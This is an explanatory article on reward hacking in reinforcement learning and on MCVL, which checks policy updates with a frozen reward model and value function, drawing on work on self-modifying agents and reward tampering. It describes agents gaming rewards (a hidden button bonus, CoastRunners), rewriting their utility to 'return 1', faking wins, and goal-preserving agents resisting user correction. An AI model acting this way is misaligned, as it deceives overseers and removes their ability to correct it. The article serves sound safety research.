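# Judging updates to a reinforcement-learning agent with a frozen reward model and value function

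## Reward models, value functions and how training goes astray

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from a numerical reward that follows its actions. The agent tries actions without being shown which are right, and a training algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought in more reward. This works as long as the reward measures what the designers want, but designers often get that wrong, and agents find ways of collecting reward that the designers didn't intend. One safeguard is to score a proposed change to the agent before adopting it, using a learned model of the reward and a learned estimate of future reward, both held fixed during the comparison. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) give the fullest version of this idea, MCVL, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*.

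### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms of reinforcement learning using a thermostat. The state is the current room temperature, and the action is switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". More generally, a policy can assign probabilities to actions. The agent influences how fast the room warms but does not control it, because the rate also depends on the physics of the room.

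Training aims to maximize the return, not just the next reward. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and the quicker route scores slightly higher. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The usual way to compare policies is by their average return, written J(π) for a policy π.

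A value function estimates future return. The state-action value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In a room at 65°F, switching the heater on brings no immediate reward, but its Q is high because the room will soon be in range. A reward model predicts only the immediate reward.

### Bootstrapping

Monte Carlo estimation measures a policy's value by running it until the task ends and adding up the rewards. Murphy points out that these totals are noisy, because each sums many random rewards, and that the method only works for tasks that end. Bootstrapping instead runs the policy for a few steps and uses a value estimate in place of the rest of the trajectory.

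Take the thermostat in a room at 67°F, with γ = 0.9 and the heater running. Suppose the next three rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and the value estimate for the situation after that is 10. (That happens to be right for a room that stays in range for ever, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.) The bootstrapped return is

0 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.81 × 1) + (0.729 × 10) = 9.0.

The observed rewards contribute 1.71 to this score and the estimate contributes the other 7.29. If the controller overshoots later and the remaining steps are worth only 5, the correct total is about 5.36 and the score is too high by 3.6. Observing more steps before bootstrapping helps because discounting shrinks the weight on the estimate, to 0.04 after 30 steps.

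The same method trains the value function itself. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that temporal-difference learning updates an estimate from other learned estimates instead of waiting for a complete return. Suppose the current state's value is 8, the reward is 0, the next state's value is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 8 to 8.1. Because of this, an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it. Murphy notes that the procedure converges under suitable conditions when the values are stored in a lookup table, but may diverge when a neural network represents them.

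### Learning from stored experience

An agent's raw experience consists of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward received and the state that followed. Many algorithms store these in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as learning from remembered transitions. This learning is off-policy because the data may come from older versions of the policy, or from random exploration, while the value function describes the policy that the agent is now moving towards. Reusing transitions reduces the new experience an agent needs, but it also means that a misleading reward, once stored, affects training repeatedly. In most of the grid-world experiments by Opryshko and colleagues, the buffer holds 10,000 transitions and each training step draws 32 of them, so a stored transition is drawn roughly 32 times in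 the 10,000 steps it takes to refill the buffer.

### Reward models for language models

Developers also use a simplified form of reinforcement learning to train large language models. In Lambert's account, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The episode usually ends there, so there are no later rewards to discount. The reward comes from a reward model instead of an environment. People compare pairs of responses, and engineers train the model to predict which one people will favour. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people favour response 1 over response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−d). Here d is the first response's score minus the second's. The probability depends only on this difference, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives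 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Training then starts from an already capable model, and engineers keep a fixed copy of that starting policy, the reference, for the whole run. The objective is the reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference. KL divergence measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. It is the average, over responses that the current policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. If a policy once gave two answers even odds and now gives them 80% and 20%, its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.19. The reference is used to measure how far the policy has moved and can't be used to judge which answer is better.

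Newer training methods add rewards from automatic checks such as unit tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these rewards are imperfect proxies too, because a checker that evaluates only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a guess with made-up reasoning attached.

### Reward hacking as a property of an update

Two rewards are in play in all of this. The observed reward is the signal that the agent receives in training; the intended reward is the one that would express what the designers want, and the agent never sees it. Opryshko and colleagues define reward hacking for a single change of policy. An update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

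J_obs(π′) > J_obs(π) and J_int(π′) < J_int(π),

that is, if the return rises under the observed reward and falls under the intended one.

For example, one of their test tasks modifies Reacher, a simulated robot arm that should move its tip to a target and loses reward for distance and effort. The modified version adds a hidden button that gives a bonus of 50 when the arm holds its tip inside a certain small region for 15 consecutive steps. An update that moves the arm from the target to the button raises the observed return and lowers the intended one. An update that makes the arm clumsy lowers both, which is ordinary failure rather than hacking. Collecting a spurious bonus is not always hacking either. In one variant of a box-pushing task, the unintended bonus is placed where it doesn't interfere with the job, so an agent that picks it up on the way loses nothing under the intended reward.

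Because the definition applies to one step at a time, it can miss reward hacking that occurs over several. Suppose the observed return goes from 10 to 8 and then to 12, while the intended return goes from 10 to 7 and stays there. On the first step both fall, and on the second the observed return rises while the intended return is unchanged. Neither step is reward hacking, but the two together are. A definition with a fixed baseline avoids this problem. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses one in which a policy optimised for the observed reward counts as hacking when its intended return falls below that of a reference policy. Someone must supply the reference policy, and the definition assumes that the two rewards are correlated under it.

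### Hackable pairs of reward functions

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks a more general question, about rewards rather than updates. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the reward while lowering the true worth. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (reward 1, true worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (reward 0, true worth 2).

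Unhackable pairs of reward functions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open region, within which one can vary the action probabilities slightly in every direction, then two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. A policy's return is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the occupancy measure (how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted). The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If two linear functions slope in even slightly different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, since those still fill a region.

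Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues state that an unhackable partner which is neither constant nor equivalent always exists for such a set, as long as at least two policies differ in their occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition: the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, rank them the opposite way, which makes the pair hackable, or tie them, which makes it constant.

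The two-policy case also connects the two definitions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse's definition to a set containing only an optimised policy and a reference policy, so hackability depends on a single comparison. Adding a direction, from old policy to new, gives the update-level definition. Over a large set, hackability means only that at least one bad pair exists. Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking" and regard their definition as arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that training would be very unlikely to find. A safeguard that judges updates can therefore work with a hackable reward, provided the reward correctly ranks the policies that training actually produces.

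### Three kinds of drift

The word "drift" can refer to three separate changes, and a remedy for one may leave the others alone.

*The policy moves away from where it began.* The KL penalty measures this movement, which Lambert gives as the reason for having the penalty. Learning requires movement, and movement is harmless in itself. The language model that shifted from even odds between two answers to 80% and 20% did so without producing any new responses, so a reward model that scored both answers accurately before the shift would still do so afterward.

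The evaluator consists of the reward model and value function, and its scores shift when someone retrains it on the policy's outputs. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and evaluator can adapt to each other in this loop and end up with the same blind spots. Freezing the evaluator prevents this drift while the freeze lasts, but it doesn't constrain the policy.

*The inputs become unfamiliar.* The policy reaches states, or writes responses, that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, so the scores there are unreliable. Wang and colleagues say that strong optimisation pushes the policy into such regions. Inputs can also become unfamiliar without any change in the policy. In a grid world called Absent Supervisor, Opryshko and colleagues pretrained the networks with supervisors always present, then made the supervisors absent half the time. Raising the number of supervisors from one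 to ten changed only what the agent saw, not the task, but the predicted rewards moved far from the true ones and the system rejected harmful experience less consistently. Freezing the evaluator cannot fix this, and a long freeze may make it worse, because the policy keeps exploring while the evaluator's data become outdated.

### How a reward model comes to endorse a hack

The example of the arm and the button shows why freezing can help. Suppose that over an episode, ignoring discounting, going to the target incurs a penalty of 5, while sitting on the button incurs a penalty of 15 and brings the bonus of 50. The observed returns are −5 and +35. A reward model trained before anyone found the button has no bonus in its data. If it generalises sensibly, it gives the two policies −5 and −15, and ranks them as the designers would.

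If the reward model keeps learning from the observed reward by minimising squared error, it will learn to predict the average reward observed for each input. Once the button transitions are in the data, that average includes the bonus. Even if the model cannot tell which of the 15 steps triggers the bonus, it will spread the 50 over the steps near the button, and the total for the policy that produced the data will be about the same. The scores become −5 and +35. The error is in the observed reward, which the model has learned accurately. Temporal-difference updates then carry the bonus back into the values of the states that lead to the button.

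Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy just before and just after each training step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. Their explanation is that the policy changes only once the value function rates the new behaviour higher, and by then the reward model does too. Reward models for language models face a similar risk when raters miss a flaw, because their approval of flawed responses becomes the next round of training data. If the raters notice the flaw, the same retraining repairs the model. Retraining helps when the new labels are closer to the intended reward than the old ones were.

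Freezing the reward model keeps the button's bonus out of the score, but it also preserves any errors the model already had. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of following the track. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would allow such a policy if the reward model had already learned to value the boosts. The model can also have undetected errors in situations its training data never covered. When the researchers froze the reward model for the rest of training and trained a simulated four-legged robot only on the model's predictions, the predicted return in one run in ten rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

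## Judging a change by the goals the agent has now

The idea of scoring a change with a fixed objective comes from theoretical work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Such a program could make itself faster or better informed. It could also rewrite the part that defines its goal, and the rewrite would look like a success when judged by the new goal. The proposed remedy is to evaluate each rewrite by the goal the program has before making it. This work usually represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to a course of events. The return is one example, with the reward as the utility of each step.

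### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a hypothetical program with two parts. One part interacts with the environment, for instance by running an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function u. The search generates replacement code together with attempted proofs that running it would be worthwhile. The theorem to prove is

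u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code).

Once the machine has a proof, it runs the new code, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher and the utility function u. But the theorem uses the current u, so the machine can adopt a new utility function only if the result provably scores higher under the current one.

If the agent keeps its present code, it also continues the search and may find something better later. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also accounts for the alternatives that the search might have produced. The proof only has to show which utility is larger, without computing either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling a subroutine's speed, which may be provably worth the moment it takes even if the exact gain is unknown.

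However, the machine must pass over every improvement it can't prove beneficial with the time and memory it has. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof at all in a given system of axioms. Schmidhuber's group had earlier built a practical alternative, the success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications unless the learner has since collected reward at a faster rate. This check needs no proofs, but it relies on the reward observed after the change, so it would accept a modification that led the learner to a spurious bonus.

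The proof requirement doesn't improve u either. Schmidhuber's standard example of u is the expected sum of future reward inputs. He remarks that if repeating one pleasure-giving action as fast as possible maximises reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, which counts as an improvement under u.

### From an argument to a proof

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies unless something counteracts them, including a tendency to protect their utility functions. In the transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) reasoned that a change to a system's goals affects everything the system does afterwards, so even a subtle change can be very bad by the goals it has now. His example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal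 of burning them, after which its actions would work against its original goal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all depend on the utility function being physically stored. A strange utility function might reward the system for storing a different one. Storing the function might take so many resources that the system benefits from deleting unused parts. And a system might add a preference for retaliating even at a loss to itself, and reveal it to an opponent, because a credible threat deters attack.

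Omohundro uses the example of a chess robot to show that the effect of preserving a goal depends on which goal it is. The robot counts its wins in a memory register. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing, and protecting that utility function also preserves the incentive to do so. He proposes defining utility by what should happen in the world instead.

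Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument about preservation into a theorem. He built on work by Orseau and Ring (2011), in which an agent can change its own program but not the hardware that runs it, and at each step adopts the program with the highest value. In Hibbard's version, a policy function π takes the history h and returns two things, an action a′ and the policy function π′ to use next. Leaving out the average over possible observations, its value is

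v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′).

The same u appears at every step, even when π′ differs from π. The agent, π*, picks the action and successor with the highest value. In Proposition 4, Hibbard states that π* always picks itself as successor under three conditions: the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy function only for a strict improvement.

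The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history another policy function would do strictly better than π*. Then it must still do strictly better after some next observation. But at that point π* chooses the best available combination of action and successor, so no other policy function can do better.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that Hibbard shows only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. They add that this is also true for an agent whose value function ignores the effects of self-modification. That agent rates changing itself and staying the same equally, so it stays the same only because of the tie-breaking rule that a change must be a strict improvement.

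### Three ways to value a self-modification

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, every action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the agent's next policy or next utility function. They measure performance by the original utility function, u₁, using the policies that really end up acting. They then compare three value functions, which differ in the utility function that scores the future and the policy that they assume will act in it:

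- The *hedonistic* value function scores each future moment with the utility function that the agent will have by then.
- The *ignorant* value function scores the future with the present utility function and assumes that the present policy will go on acting.
- The *realistic* value function also uses the present utility function, but it takes the future actions from whatever policy the modification would install.

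The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the maximum utility. After this command, the agent has no reason to make the good chess moves its designers wanted.

For example, suppose the agent now wins 60% of its games and would win 5% if it stopped trying. Each win has utility 1, each game is one step, and γ is 0.9, so a utility of 1 in every game has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

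| Value function | Scores the future with | Assumes actions from | Value of no change | Value of "return 1" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future utility function | Present or future policy | 6 | 10 | An agent that acts only to survive |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | 6 | 6 | Accidental self-damage |
| Realistic | Present utility function | Future policy | 6 | 0.5 | Resistance to correction |

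The hedonistic agent makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that installing a constant utility of 1 is always optimal for it, because this yields a value of 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy can achieve. Predicting the future policy correctly doesn't prevent the change, since the new utility function assigns 1 to whatever that policy does. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to keep itself running and to stop anyone from restoring the old function. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and Everitt and colleagues don't settle which outcome to expect.

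An optimal ignorant agent may or may not make the change, because two policies that differ only in a self-modification get the same ignorant value. It might damage its own circuits, for example, because its calculation assumes that its current policy will keep acting afterwards.

The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, since the change would lower its value from 6 to 0.5. Realistic agents perform well by u₁, which Everitt and colleagues admit is "nearly tautological", because the realistic value is just the expected u₁-utility. Their main theorem adds that if the initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function, then every policy the agent later switches to also acts optimally by u₁.

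The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an agent with an optimal policy is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so installing that successor would lower the expected value, and the agent won't do it. Successors that tie for the highest value all act equally well, so the agent can choose any of them, and Hibbard's rule about strict improvement is unnecessary. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. A successor might also behave badly in situations the agent's own actions never lead to, which doesn't affect what the agent does.

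The theorem assumes *modification independence*, which means that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the environment may depend on its moves and observations but not on which modifications it made. This rules out Omohundro's case of deterrence, where an opponent reacts to the utility function itself. It also means that the designers needn't write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Everitt and colleagues count that as an advantage, because such a penalty would have to exempt useful modifications, which may be hard to specify.

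Even so, the realistic chess agent might take a shortcut, such as altering the chess program to report a win after every move. The agent's utility function is the reward it receives, and the theorem shows only that the agent won't replace that function.

### Keeping the present reward function while planning

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to reward functions that can change while the agent is running, either because the designers correct them or because the agent interferes. Write S_t for the state at time t, Θ_t for the parameters of the reward function in force at that time, and R(S; Θ) for the reward that parameters Θ give to state S. At time k, a standard agent chooses its action to maximise the expected value of

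Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed from t = k+1 to the end of the episode.

Under *current-reward-function optimisation* the agent instead maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps.

The two objectives differ only in the subscript on Θ. In the standard objective, an action that changes the later reward function can raise the total. The other objective evaluates rewards with Θ_k, which is already fixed when the agent acts at time k, so changing later parameters can't raise the total directly. The paper credits this idea to Schmidhuber. The reward function is frozen for only one decision, and at time k+1 the agent plans with Θ_{k+1}, whatever its value.

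As a result, an agent may undo its own work. It might push rocks into a goal area and then, after a correction, clear them out to make room for diamonds. The paper calls this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguishes two kinds of agent by how they plan for it. A *TI-considering* agent, which is the same as the realistic agent, predicts that its later actions will serve its later reward functions. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will keep following its current reward function.

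The TI-considering agent works backwards from the last step. For every state and every reward function it might have by then, it predicts the action it would take. It uses those predictions to evaluate earlier actions, judging each by the reward function it would have when taking that action. The TI-ignoring agent only has to simulate the states that each candidate policy would lead to and add up their rewards under Θ_k, without predicting changes in the reward function. Everitt and colleagues tentatively suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent goes on to take, may be TI-considering, and that Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, may be TI-ignoring.

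The paper then asks when these agents have an incentive to influence their own reward function. It relies on three assumptions, which together correspond to the earlier modification independence:

- The reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other parties can inspect it, because the agent could then gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.
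- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it reveals nothing about how the state will develop. This fails if the way a user responds to a change gives away something useful, in which case the agent might make the change just to see the response.
- It is *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a given time depends on the state at that time and not on the reward parameters then in force. Omohundro's strange utility function, which pays the system for storing a different one, breaks this assumption.

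If all three assumptions hold, the only incentive a TI-considering agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function at all. This result requires only the private and state-based assumptions, because the agent plans as though it will never observe the later reward functions. The argument uses causal diagrams, in which an agent can have an incentive to influence its reward function only if a causal path runs from its action through the later reward function to the reward it is maximising. The existence of such a path doesn't prove that the agent will use it.

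### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds around. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area, and the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. Both start with the wrong sign, so the agent gets +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The grid has a tile for each parameter, and stepping on a tile flips the sign of its parameter. A user stands on another tile, and if the agent passes over it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. The designers assume that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

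To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and count the reward for a single step after the agent has finished moving them.

| What the agent does | What it then gathers | Reward received | Reward by the initial function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the diamond parameter to +1 and avoids the user | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids the user and both parameter tiles | Rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
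| Passes the user | Diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it receives, so it sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything. A TI-considering agent judges outcomes by the initial reward function. It predicts that passing the user would turn it into a diamond gatherer, which scores −1 under that function, and that flipping the parameter would lower its score to 0. It therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks.

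The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather the rock on either route, so it compares the routes only by length. It takes the direct route, which passes the user. The user corrects the parameters, and from then on the agent gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

So the agent that protects its goals does worst by the intended reward. It refuses to tamper with the reward function and refuses to let the user correct it for the same reason. It judges both changes by its initial reward function, so it can't tell that the user's version is better. Everitt and colleagues already listed this among the problems of realistic agents in 2016, along with two related ones. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its utility function gradually will tend to modify itself so that it stops learning. One that is supposed to try unfamiliar actions may remove that habit too, because exploration usually lowers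 expected utility according to its current beliefs.

The TI-ignoring agent got the right result only because the user was standing on the direct route. It had no incentive to seek the user out, and if a parameter tile had been on that route instead, it would have walked over the tile. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They also discuss uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent can plan for corrections but cannot steer what it learns from them.

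### From known goals to estimated ones

All of these results take the agent's utility function as given. Everitt and colleagues write that safety against self-modification "is of little consolation if the original utility function is bad", and the 2021 paper leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward function. For example, pressing the robot arm's hidden button involves no tampering, because the observed reward function as written gives the bonus. A realistic agent with that function as its utility function would press the button.

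A correct reward function can also receive false inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, and the reward function counts them even when frozen. Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of from its raw observations. In his examples, the agent avoids corrupting its observations because it needs them to keep the model accurate. Everitt and colleagues regard this as a solution only if the reward function interprets the agent's internal model correctly.

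The theorems also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. In the 2016 model, each action specifies the agent's next policy, and Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The agent has no such specification for a training update, which changes a network's parameters slightly and may affect behaviour noticeably only after many more updates. The model also doesn't count ordinary learning as self-modification. It treats Q-learning as one fixed policy from histories to actions, although the action Q-learning takes in a given state changes as it learns. A practical version such as MCVL has to treat learning updates as the modifications and estimate their eventual effects.

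Finally, the realistic agent computes its expected utility exactly, while a learning agent has a reward model and a value function that may both be wrong. These errors may not matter much for a change as drastic as "return 1", because 6 and 0.5 are far apart. But they can matter if an update lowers the chess agent's win rate from 60% to 55%, which reduces the true value from 6 to 5.5. If the agent estimates the old policy's value accurately but overestimates the new one's by 0.6, the new policy scores 6.1 against 6 and the update passes. The agent would correctly reject the update if it overestimated both values by 0.6, because the old policy would score 6.6 and the new one 6.1.

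## Scoring a policy with a frozen reward model and value function

The policies' true values were known in the chess example, but a learning agent has to estimate them. MCVL runs each policy for a limited number of steps, adds up a reward model's predicted rewards for those steps, and uses a value function to estimate the rewards that come later. Opryshko and colleagues keep both networks fixed during a comparison, then let them continue learning.

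### Computing the score

To score a policy:

1. Pick a state s₀ in which episodes can begin.
2. Run the policy for n steps, taking each next state from the environment or from a learned model of it.
3. At each step t, multiply the reward model's prediction R̂(s_t, a_t) by γ^t and add it to the total.
4. At the last state s_n, find the action a_n that the policy would take there, and add γ^n × Q̂(s_n, a_n), where Q̂ is the value function's estimate.
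5. Repeat this from k start states and average the totals.

One run therefore gives

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γ R̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) R̂(s_(n−1), a_(n−1)) + γ^n Q̂(s_n, a_n).

This is the bootstrapped return from the thermostat example, with predicted rewards in place of observed ones. Even if the rollout takes place in the real environment, the score doesn't include the environment's actual rewards. When the robot arm reaches the hidden button during a rollout, the bonus counts only if the reward model predicts it.

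The choice of start states can affect the comparison between policies. Opryshko and colleagues at first scored policies from the agent's current state. In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can't remove a rock from the goal area, so once a rock was there, the comparison always gave the same result. They solved this by scoring from the beginning of an episode.

In most of their grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues set γ to 0.95, n to 30 and k to 20, so scoring one policy takes 600 steps. One rollout is enough if neither the environment nor the policy is random. In a task where tomato plants dry out at random, they use 100 rollouts. If single rollouts have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two policies' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.63 with 20 independent rollouts per policy, and 0.28 with 100. They reduce this noise further by giving both policies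 the same start states and random seeds, so that a lucky start raises both scores.

A learned model of the environment can replace the real one if it preserves the ranking of the policies. In the box-pushing task, a model trained on 50 episodes of random exploration worked as well as the true environment. Errors in such a model compound from step to step, which limits how large n can usefully be.

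### Why the score needs both models

Without the value function, the score would omit all rewards after step n. For a policy that earns the same reward at every step, the omitted share of the return is γ^n. With γ at 0.95, this is 77% for n = 5 and 21% for n = 30. A policy that collects rewards early but leaves the agent stuck afterwards would score too high.

Without the rollout, n is 0 and the score is just Q̂(s₀, a₀). This depends on the policy only through its first action, so two policies that take the same first action and then differ would always get the same score. The rollout lets the reward model score what the new policy does.

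Short rollouts can also rank policies incorrectly. In preliminary experiments with a much smaller n, Opryshko and colleagues found that a hacking policy that stayed in one place sometimes outscored a better policy that first had to cross several low-reward states. Increasing n solved the problem.

For example, suppose staying put earns 0.3 per step, which is worth 6 in total when γ is 0.95. The better policy earns nothing for six steps and 1 per step from then on, which is worth 14.7. The value function correctly gives 6 for staying put, but it was trained on little data from the other route and gives 5 for every state along it. With n = 5, the better policy's rollout ends before any reward arrives, so it scores 0.774 × 5 = 3.9, less than the 6 for staying put. With n = 30, the rollout includes 24 rewarded steps, which contribute 10.4, and the value function adds 1.1. The better policy now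 scores higher, 11.5 to 6, even though the value function is as wrong as before.

### How wrong a score can be

Opryshko and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a score from the errors of the two models. Let ε_R be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the reward model's prediction and the intended reward. Let ε_Q be the largest gap between the value function's estimate and the true value, under the intended reward, of continuing with the policy being scored. If rollouts follow the environment's true dynamics and there are enough of them to average out the noise, the score differs from the policy's true intended return by at most

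(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γ^n × ε_Q.

The first term bounds the error from the n predicted rewards. Each reward is wrong by at most ε_R, and discounting multiplies the error at step t by γ^t, so the total is at most ε_R × (1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)). The second term is the value function's error, discounted over n steps by a factor of γ^n.

With γ = 0.95 and ε_R = 0.02, the bound behaves as follows.

| Rollout steps n | Reward term | Value term if ε_Q = 0.5 | Bound if ε_Q = 0.5 | Bound if ε_Q = 0.3 |
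|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Longer rollouts replace value error with accumulated reward error, and the bound approaches ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 0.4 here. They lower the bound only if ε_Q is greater than this limit. Opryshko and colleagues expect that it usually will be, because the reward model evaluates the new policy's behaviour, while the value function was never trained on the new policy.

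The figure of 0.4 is also an upper bound on the error of a value function computed exactly from this reward model for the policy being scored. So a value error of 0.5 must come partly from something else, such as imperfect training or a value function that describes a different policy.

Small reward errors matter more when the discount factor is higher. The robot tasks use γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.02 at every step could add up to 2.

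### When a comparison is right

MCVL accepts an update if the new policy's score is at least as high as that of the policy it is compared with. Call the bound on each score's error ε. Opryshko and colleagues prove three results about this rule:

- *Safety.* If the update lowers the intended return by more than 2ε, MCVL rejects it.
- *Permissiveness.* If the update raises the intended return by more than 2ε, MCVL accepts it.
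- *Bounded degradation.* If MCVL accepts an update, the update lowers the intended return by at most 2ε.

The factor of 2 appears because each score can be off by up to ε, in opposite directions. With n = 30 in the table's first case, ε is 0.42 and 2ε is 0.84. Suppose the old policy is truly worth 10 and the new one 9. At worst, the old policy scores 9.58 and the new one 9.42, so the rule still rejects the update. If the new policy is worth 9.5, it might score 9.92 and pass. Permissiveness follows from the same argument with the policies swapped. Bounded degradation is the contrapositive of safety, so if the rule accepts an update, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most 2ε.

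When rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.95, returns lie between −20 and 20, so a loss of 0.84 is about 2% of the range. That is small for one decision, but training can involve thousands of decisions, and the result doesn't rule out many small losses adding up to a large one.

### Worst-case errors and shared errors

Nobody can calculate ε in practice, because it measures error against the intended reward. Testing the reward model on fresh data shows only how well it predicts the observed reward, which can be misleading. A model that has learned the robot arm's bonus of 50 predicts the observed reward very well, but its predictions near the button are far from the intended reward. A model trained without the bonus fails the test on those transitions, even though it is the better judge.

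The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes that the largest error anywhere occurs at every step, always in the same direction. One badly predicted state can raise ε_R even if neither policy visits it. The three results require only that the total scores of the two policies being compared be within ε of their true values.

As in the chess example, errors that affect both policies equally cancel. If the reward model is 0.02 too high everywhere, the error adds 0.31 to both scores over a 30-step rollout and leaves the difference unchanged. But if it is 0.02 too high along one policy's path and 0.02 too low along the other's, the difference is off by 0.63. Opryshko and colleagues expect errors to largely cancel in MCVL because both policies share the same frozen networks, start states and transition model.

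Errors plausibly cancel when two policies visit similar states, because their scores then contain similar errors. This is less plausible when a hack takes the agent to new states. The arm's path to the button and its path to the target depend on different predictions, and there is no particular reason for those to be wrong by the same amount. Cancellation therefore helps most with small changes in behaviour, where mistakes usually matter less.

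### Why a value function goes out of date

The intended reward for an action in a given state stays the same when the policy changes, but the value of that state changes because it depends on what the agent will do next. A value function that is exactly right when it is frozen can therefore be wrong later, even if the environment and the rewards never change.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 per step at station A, and γ is 0.9. The old policy stays at A, which is worth 10. Moving to station B earns 2 immediately. From B, the old policy would return to A and earn nothing for that step, so its value at B is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The new policy moves to B and stays there, earning nothing more, so its true value is 2.

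Under the old value function, moving to B is worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, slightly more than staying at A. That estimate relies on the robot returning to A, which it doesn't do under the new policy.

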